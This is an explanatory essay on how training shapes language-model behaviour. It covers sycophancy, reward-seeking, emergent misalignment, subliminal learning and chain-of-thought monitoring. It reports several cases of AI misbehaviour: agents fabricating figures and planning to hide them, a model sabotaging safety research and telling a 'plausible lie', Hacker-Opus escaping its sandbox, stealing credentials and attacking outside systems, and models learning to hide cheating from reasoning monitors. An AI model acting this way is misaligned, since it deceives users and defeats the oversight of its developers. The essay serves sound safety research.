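OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's relationship with ChatGPT develops over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) described several changes in the update, which was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but together they had weakened the main reward, which had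 been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.3 higher on users' ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.02 lower overall (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3). Once ratings make up more than 25%, it scores higher. Two changes that each raised the ratings' share from 20% to 24% would look safe if the developer tested them separately, but together they would raise it to 28%, and training would favor flattery.

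The update passed most of its tests:

- The automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy.

OpenAI's release process included no evaluation that measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the model because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used to train the update. A trait that training strengthens because it pleases raters will also raise the model's score in a test based on ratings.

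OpenAI could see that something was wrong within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the release, and one would probably have caught the problem without any theory of training. Predicting how the combined changes would behave before running them would have been much harder. OpenAI hasn't published the runs that would show how much each change contributed, so its account of the cause is plausible but unconfirmed.

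### Instructions to hide errors

In both of those cases, users noticed the trait in finished products. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. One report was about text that users would normally never see.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an AI agent working on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. During reinforcement learning, instances of GPT-5.6 Sol began adding instructions to these summaries about what to conceal. 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露GPT-5.6 Sol异常行为* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes two cases. In one, an agent building a financial model couldn't find the historical data the user wanted. In its summary, it suggested filling a worksheet with plausible figures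 for 2024, disclosing this only if asked, and giving only a link to the file in the final reply. In the other, an agent without internet access was compiling a catalogue of suppliers. It noted that some sources might not match their labels and advised against mentioning this in the final result unless necessary.

According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, such instructions appeared in 2.15% of Sol's summaries and 0.27% of GPT-6 Astra's. A monitoring system detected the behaviour on 9 July, 40 days after Sol's training run ended. TRT Haber reports that, according to OpenAI, misleading answers had earned higher rewards during training, which encouraged the model to pursue misleading strategies from one stretch of text to the next.

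The policy gradient makes this explanation plausible. If a grader doesn't detect that some figures in a complete-looking spreadsheet are made up, it may score the spreadsheet higher than an honest report that the data are missing. If the summaries count as part of the rollout, the higher score makes everything in them more likely, including the advice to keep quiet. The concealment would help earn the reward, because a grader that detected the invented figures would presumably lower the score. But the published reporting includes no comparison, like the one OpenAI made for goblins, of scores with and without the instructions, so the size of the reward gap is unknown.

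The later stretches of work did not always follow the instructions, and OpenAI has fixed this specific behaviour. All six reports concern models in training or testing, and the company says it found no harm to users. The delay is still worrying because the evidence was in the record. If 2.15% of summaries contained such instructions throughout the run, a person reading 100 at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one. At Astra's rate of 0.27%, the chance would have been 24%, and reading about 1,000 would have raised it to 93%. The reader would also have had to recognise the problem, which is easier with an instruction to hide something than with a subtle change of tone.

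Another of the six reports involves a similar shortcut. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page for its answer. It found the right lakes but couldn't supply the citation, so it posted its answer online and cited that page.

### Reward-seeking

A model that fabricates a figure for a spreadsheet may have learned a trick that applies only to spreadsheets, or it may have learned more generally to work out what the grader wants and provide it. Researchers call this more general behaviour reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can exploit a flaw in its tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

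Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that wants to help the user if the grader and the user prefer the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set the two against each other. They took two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain style of Python code, called a list comprehension, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers computed:

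grader gap = share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. This comparison improves on only telling a model that graders like comprehensions. In that case, the model might write more of them because the prompt mentioned them, or because it inferred that the user liked them too.

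The team applied the method to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that used RL to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and fairly flat. This matters because a late checkpoint that only absorbed new documents more readily should have shown larger gaps for every authority.

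The model's honesty changed as well. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. The late checkpoint was much more likely than the early one to keep or break its promise according to what it believed the grader rewarded. The same thing happened in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. A developer who saw only the honest behaviour might conclude that training had made the model honest, when its honesty depended on whether it believed the grader rewarded it.

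Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose inclinations they knew. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. The team also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy had learned to please.

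These checks make the measure credible for comparing checkpoints, but they don't show how reward-seeking a released model is, because o3's released version also had safety training and newer models have had much more RL. A gap of 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b suggests that the tendency isn't limited to one company's unfinished checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. This is only indirect support, since a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

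Redwood Research has proposed a "behavioral selection model" that could explain why RL would favour such a general trait. In this model, training strengthens a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The pattern's initial likelihood also matters, like the starting value of *p* in the growth formula. Working out what the grader rewards can raise scores in mathematics, coding and office work, whereas a fondness for goblins does so only under a peculiar grader. Many kinds of task could therefore reinforce the more general trait through shared parameters. This explanation fits the o3 results, though the experiment didn't test it against others.

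Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows an unwanted trait. If outputs with the trait score 0.05 higher than those without it, a penalty of 0.06 makes them score 0.01 lower, and the trait should start to shrink. This is a sensible remedy for mentions of goblins, which a program can count. It is much less dependable for reward-seeking, because whatever applies the penalty is another grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may change only what the model believes graders reward, not its habit of acting on those beliefs.

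Developers could also try to remove information about graders from the training data. In *Puria's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Puria (2026) supports removing details of specific training environments and tests, but not yet general knowledge of how grading works. Models currently seem to follow automated graders' criteria literally but pay more attention to what people mean. A model that could no longer tell graders from people might take the literal approach with people too. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but says researchers can't yet predict which motivation would replace the one they removed.

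## How training on a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere

OpenAI rewarded a playful style in one of ChatGPT's personalities, and the others began mentioning goblins too. Fine-tuning can also cause broader and more harmful changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

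### Insecure code and two controls

Betley and colleagues collected about 6,000 requests for coding help and paired each with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, such as how to make a quick buck. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model.

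The study had two controls, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second one contained the same flawed code, the flaws alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant needs bad intentions to slip in insecure code unasked, but not to supply it on request.

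The training record was complete and small enough to read. A careful reader would have predicted that the model would write insecure code, but would have needed a theory of how models generalise from such examples to predict how its behaviour would change on other tasks.

### Why the general solution wins

A model can fit the insecure-code training data by learning only to write vulnerable code. It can also fit the data by becoming harmful in general, since a harmful assistant would write vulnerable code too. This is another case of underspecification, and the training setup's inductive bias determines which solution the model learns.

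Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used bad medical, financial and sporting advice to study whether models learn to be harmful only on the subject they are trained on or more generally. To get a model that gave bad medical advice but stayed harmless elsewhere, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency (how much the loss falls for a small change in the parameters) and stability (how well the loss stays low when the weights are slightly disturbed).

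A toy calculation shows how fine-tuning on one subject can make a model harmful on all of them, because the general change is smaller than the narrow one. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a bad answer to a medical question by 3*g* + *c*, where *g* is a parameter that makes the model harmful on every subject and *c* is one that affects only medicine. The factor of 3 reflects an assumption that pretraining has already given the model a strong general ability to produce harmful characters. Raising the log-odds by 5 with *c* alone requires *c* = 5. Gradient descent from zero moves *g* three times as fast as *c*, so it achieves the same increase at *g* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.5. This point is about 1.6 from the start, less than a third of the distance needed with *c* alone. Bad medical answers then rise from 2% to 75%, and bad answers on every other subject rise from 2% to 65%.

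The factor of 3 is invented, and researchers have no established way to calculate its equivalent for a real model before fine-tuning. So they can use this explanation to make sense of the result, but not yet to predict which narrow tasks will have broad effects.

Turner and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a very small adapter, a set of extra parameters added to a frozen network. They found that the direction in which the adapter pushed the model's activity turned sharply over a short stretch of training, and that misaligned behaviour emerged at about the same time. A developer who saves checkpoints often enough could compare those from before and after the turn.

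Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution that needed no penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules, hoping one would reach the same training loss with less misalignment. None clearly did, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as the team sampled more answers. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. The search covered only one model and one dataset, so another method may still find a narrow solution.

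### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Developers rarely fine-tune on bad examples alone. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. The rate rose to 25.0% when they added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the training data. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with this instruction was still 22.3%.

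The cue can also be non-technical. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and the 20% that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Training on good examples afterwards works better, though not perfectly. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the Python format, about ten times its rate on the plain questions. The original control, training on insecure code requested for teaching, also turned out to cause some misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained this way behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o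 hardly showed this effect.

Anyone with the training file can build such tests, because the file contains the cues. An outside evaluator who has only the finished model has to guess that fish might be a cue.

### When the model learns to cheat

In all these experiments, people made the bad examples on purpose, but reward hacking can produce them during RL without anyone intending it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the company's own RL environments where those tricks worked. At about the point where the model learned to cheat, its scores on several unrelated tests of misalignment rose too.

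The researchers also gave the model programming work on the study that was testing it, and it tried to undermine that work in 12% of attempts. The Decoder reports that the model produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. In another case, when asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and should hide this. It then made up what it called a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people.

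MacDiarmid and colleagues found a simple remedy called inoculation prompting. They added a line to the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and an open set of 103 programming problems. The tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail, and the instructions hinted at tricks such as exiting the program before the tests ran. Within 24 updates, the models that discovered the tricks were using them almost every time. Their misalignment rose along with the cheating, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. When the prompt said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this setting, the models still cheated but scored about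 as well on alignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this remedy in a separate replication, so it isn't dependable everywhere.

Permission to cheat might help because it leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model cheats in 2% of attempts without permission and 90% with it. Reaching 99% takes a log-odds increase of 8.5 without permission but only 2.4 with it, so training with permission puts less pressure on parameters that the model also uses elsewhere. Permission may also help by changing what cheating implies about character. A model trained on a great deal of human writing associates cheating with bad character, but following an instruction to exploit a test doesn't require a bad character.

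Another experiment by Jose and Stastny suggests that the first reason, the size of the change, isn't a full explanation. Before RL, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. It also learned to cheat faster than before. It became more misaligned than the model without the documents, though it should have become less so if only the size of the change mattered. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, averaged over ten measures, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without either documents or permission.

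Documents did work when they linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model hadn't previously connected with it. Models that learned to cheat then adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but are less effective at overriding an old one. It was hard to tell from the model's statements before RL whether the documents had created a new association or failed to override an old one.

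### Hacker-Opus

Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026 with a much larger run. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues (2026) used RL to train an Opus-sized model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They think ordinary training could plausibly have produced a similar model if Anthropic hadn't worked hard to prevent and detect reward hacking.

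In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. One test imitated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In another, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target seemed real, then attacked Hugging Face anyway. The checkpoint the run started from never made an unauthorised attack in these tests. Hacker-Opus also gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

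Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and misbehaviour wouldn't earn a reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current episode. Its written reasoning was strongly directed at getting a high score, which fits reward-seeking much better than general malice. By contrast, the model in the 2025 study had sabotaged safety research, and the models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to people who were merely bored.

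### What might explain the difference

The features that a model's training examples share may affect how its behaviour changes elsewhere. Hacker-Opus was rewarded for cheating in 80 environments, all of which had a grader, so "do whatever the grader scores highly" would have worked in every one. The insecure code examples had no visible grader, and their most obvious shared feature was harm to the user. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Harmless Reward Hacks Can Generalize to Misalignment in LLMs* describes models that learned from examples of harmless cheating in low-stakes tasks, and some of them went on to talk about subjugating humanity or tried to copy their own weights to avoid deletion.

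Those models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers they might never have given themselves. RL uses a model's own rollouts, so it may change the model's character less. Dubiński and colleagues tested a similar idea by training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that called for them. When the same prompt appeared in a later test, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. However, the models studied by MacDiarmid and by Jose and Stastny became broadly misaligned through RL, so RL alone doesn't explain Hacker-Opus's behaviour.

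The starting models also differed. In one version of the 2025 experiment, the model had learned about reward hacks from synthetic documents, and Jose and Stastny found that such documents can themselves add misalignment. Hacker-Opus started from a checkpoint that behaved well in the same security tests. Its earlier training may have given it a robust character in ordinary conversation that RL mostly did not change.

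The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones, the misalignment appeared in response to cues from the bad examples. For Hacker-Opus, a visible grader could be such a cue. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that further training with human feedback left their model well behaved in some contexts and misaligned in others. This explanation fits the most evidence, but nobody has published training runs that vary the starting model, the training method and the presence of a grader one at a time.

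If that is right, it is only modestly reassuring that Hacker-Opus's bad behaviour is contained. Automated tests check much of the ordinary work that coding agents do, and a model could easily mistake them for a grader. Richard Qi and colleagues also warn that normal alignment evaluations barely reveal that anything is wrong with Hacker-Opus. The training record would help a great deal here, because someone who read the rollouts could see the cheating. But they would need a theory to predict how the cheating would affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

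### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, can change a model through data that contains nothing a reader could object to, unlike every dataset described so far.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the original procedure closely:

1. They instruct a model, the teacher, to love an animal such as cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
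2. A program discards any completion that is badly formatted or contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining completions, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of the original model's answers and in 50.4% of the student's at the best setting. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could also pass from teacher to student.

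They gave a mathematical argument for why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Let *d* be the small change in parameters that gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J* × *d*, where *J* is the table of derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step towards copying that output, with half the squared error as the loss, its parameters change by:

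student's change = learning rate × *J*ᵀ × *J* × *d*

Multiplying each entry of the student's change by the matching entry of *d* and adding up the results shows whether the student moves towards the teacher. The total is the learning rate times the squared length of *J* × *d*, which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. If *d* was itself a gradient step that strengthened a trait, and both steps are small, the student's step also strengthens that trait or leaves it unchanged.

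The two-weight model from earlier, *y* = *w*1*x*1 + *w*2*x*2, illustrates this. Teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0). The trait is outputting 1 for the input (1, 0), and a step of training on it moves the teacher to (0.4, 0). The student is trained only on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher now outputs 0.4. Matching that output moves the student to (0.2, 0.2). Its output for (1, 0) rises from 0 to 0.2, although it was never trained on that input. A student that started at (0.5, 0.5) would also end up at (0.2, 0.2), but its output for (1, 0) would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, away from the trait, because matching the teacher would also require removing differences unrelated to the trait.

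The argument covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines a full training run in a small network with 13 outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with ten of the outputs. The student then learned to copy only the teacher's other three outputs, using only images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

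At most steps, the gradient for copying the teacher pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from every step, the student copied the teacher just as well but recognised only 10% of the digits. This is good evidence that the component caused the improvement in digit recognition in this network. The method is hard to turn into a remedy, because removing the component requires a measure of the trait, which the developer may not know about.

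### Does the student need the same starting point?

Cloud and colleagues saw little transfer between different models, which fitted their argument. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more concrete explanation for language models. The team found that telling a model to love cats works much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student can imitate those written numbers by learning a similar vector, which then makes it favour cats too. When the team removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. Another model represents cats differently, so the same change in the written numbers wouldn't lead it to the same preference. *Subliminal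 Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the teacher as a nearly random network, whose outputs can be traced back only through the same random connections.

A shared starting point helps but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small Pythia models that differed in initial weights, pretraining data order, or both. For each pairing, they counted the students that favoured the target animal more than every control student did.

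| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last row shows a weak but real effect. It represents 5,010 students, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. This doesn't contradict the one-step argument, which gives a condition under which transfer should happen but doesn't rule out transfer when that condition isn't met.

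Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it depended on the size of the adapter used for fine-tuning, usually faded when the test instructions differed from those in training, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also got it with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found insufficient. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students had become worse at language.

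The effect was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In this method, which developers increasingly use in post-training, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, although the text didn't mention bears. Filtering the text can't remove information that reaches the student through the probabilities. When the team excluded animal names from the loss in a related version of the method, transfer within the same model fell sharply but didn't disappear.

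### Harmless data and helpful data

Fine-tuning can have side effects even when no misaligned model wrote the data. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary instruction data could weaken their safety training, so that they complied with harmful requests more often. Those models are old, but Zhang and colleagues found something related in 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen models on answers to chemistry questions from the website Stack Exchange, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

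Harmless data doesn't always do this. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment. Further training may do damage in two ways, by making a model forget part of its safety training and by teaching it something harmful. Training on the downvoted answers could have done both, while training on the upvoted ones presumably did mostly the first. So the 2023 result is still a warning, but it doesn't let us predict which harmless datasets will do damage.

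Good behaviour can also spread beyond the task being trained. In June 2026 OpenAI published *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They added a small amount of training for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to an otherwise standard RL mixture. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of RL without this addition on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered subjects including deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. Training on health conversations alone also improved scores on reward hacking and deception. When the team instead left health and science out of the added data, the model still did better on health.

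The improvements also persisted when researchers pushed the model towards bad behaviour. Prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona had less effect, while prompts for helpful health answers worked as well as before. Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. This degraded its medical answers somewhat less than a comparison model's, and its behaviour on other subjects far less. But the comparison model had received no RL, so ordinary RL might account for part of the difference, as the team acknowledges.

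Hacker-Opus also suggests caution, because all of those evaluations have a grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that good behaviour learned to please a grader might not carry over to situations without one. The health results show that the good behaviour carries over to other subjects. To find out whether it also persists without a grader, OpenAI would need a test like the one with contrasting beliefs about what graders reward.

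### What the data file leaves out

The effect of fine-tuning depends partly on the starting model, so someone who reads the training file and removes the bad examples may still be unable to say what the model will learn. Before any narrow fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded models' internal activity while the models read evaluation questions. Using only this activity, which the training file contains no information about, the researchers could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning.

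A reader also can't tell from the file whether a cat-loving model or an ordinary one produced the numbers. A statistical comparison might reveal a difference, at least for some models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's completions, and in the Pythia models this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. Someone with a clean set of numbers from the same model could therefore notice that the frequencies differed, but couldn't tell from them that the difference had anything to do with cats.

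Testing a teacher model helps predict what its students will learn, but its training record matters too. Tang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer bears, using documents that stated the preference at the beginning. Its preference was about as strong as that of a teacher whose documents stated it at the end, but its students picked up much less of the preference than the other teacher's students did.

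The person fine-tuning a model has to train it to find out how its behaviour will change, then test it on subjects the data never mentions and with prompts that look like the data. A control run on similar but harmless data shows which changes come from the bad examples and which would have followed any fine-tuning. A trial on a different checkpoint is less reliable. In one Pythia model, numbers generated by a teacher based on the step-85,000 checkpoint had more effect on later checkpoints than on a student starting from that same checkpoint, so a trial on that checkpoint would have underestimated the data's effect on the finished model.

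## When training acts on the reasoning that monitors read

Tests of a model's answers can miss misbehaviour that appears only with a particular cue, so developers also look at its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Suppose a coding agent writes a program that passes every test but works only for the inputs those tests use. From the code alone, this could be an honest mistake. But if the agent wrote beforehand that the tests check only three inputs and that it would hard-code the answers, a monitor, usually another language model, can recognise the program as cheating.

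OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, reasoning has also helped researchers judge whether a model knows it is being tested and whether it has harmful goals that other evaluations haven't yet revealed.

In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning gives a full and accurate picture of how the model reached its answer. The company relies on a weaker claim, that a model can think about a subject it leaves out of its text only within single passes through the network, which limits how elaborate the thinking can be. A model would therefore have difficulty hiding a long plan, but it may still be able to hide a motive or a suspicion.

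### How a reward changes the text

The policy gradient acts on a rollout's reasoning even if the grader never sees it. This becomes dangerous when the score depends on how the reasoning is worded.

Suppose the agent writes the same hard-coded program in two rollouts. In one, it admits in its reasoning that the program is a cheat. In the other, it describes the same plan as "handling the required cases". A grader that sees only the program gives both a score of 0.8, so training favours neither wording. A grader that also reads the reasoning might give the frank rollout 0.3 and the vague one 0.8. Training then favours the vague wording, although the program is just as bad. It would also favour a proper solution, but a model that seldom finds one will rarely be rewarded for it, whereas it can easily change a few words.

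Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can learn to hide its intention to cheat while continuing to cheat. After such training, if the monitor finds nothing wrong, the model may be honest or may have learned to keep that intention out of its written reasoning.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the chain of thought during part of the RL for some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It found the cases by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect this kind of mistake automatically. OpenAI shared a draft of its account with outside researchers, and Redwood Research responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's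 rollouts, but according to the review, it is unclear whether that is a share of all the model's RL or only of one portion.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done substantial damage, partly because the grader's scores hardly seemed to depend on the reasoning. A grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it, and had slightly different instructions, agreed with each other.

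OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code for this score, called g-mean², in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. It multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it clears, so a monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.72. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

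OpenAI ran separate experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one of them, the grading affected more samples than it had in any released model but didn't change the properties that the company measured.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But he tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things in their reasoning.

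### An effect too rare to measure

Redwood's review shows how this could have happened without affecting OpenAI's measurements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marked down only those rollouts. This would make graders with and without access to the reasoning disagree about one rollout in a thousand. Two graders with slightly different instructions could easily disagree about 3%, so OpenAI's comparison would not detect such a small effect. The model could learn to leave the goal out of its reasoning, and its monitorability score would not change if the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

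In earlier OpenAI runs, monitorability held steady on average but fell on some tasks that models could do with less reasoning.

In Redwood's scenario, the grader penalises mentions of the goal in 1.5% × 0.1% of all rollouts, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as high, which would be right if the model mentioned the goal in 1% of the affected rollouts. Frontier RL runs are so large that even 15 in a million could be a lot of training. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, it would be 150 million tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the true total because it is commercially sensitive. The reviewer thinks the affected portion could exceed the RL in almost any published research on how quickly monitorability degrades, though the corrected figure makes that less likely.

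The predictions of the growth formula for traits in RL depend heavily on its assumptions. Suppose mentioning the goal lowers the score by a full point in 1.5% of rollouts and has no effect in the rest, for an average gap of 0.015. Over 150 units of training, mentions then fall from 0.1% of rollouts to about 0.01%. The formula's slower version, which assumes that a single number controls the trait, predicts almost no fall.

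Nobody has a theory for deciding which of these answers is right for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the estimate has to come from experiments. OpenAI's experiments are good evidence about the properties they covered, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Rare admissions may respond to training at a different speed, and Redwood's reviewer would like OpenAI to test properties more similar to them.

The rest of the evidence is more reassuring the more the reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered his scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. He found the account very reasonable if undisclosed evidence supports it, but not at all convincing to someone who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively.

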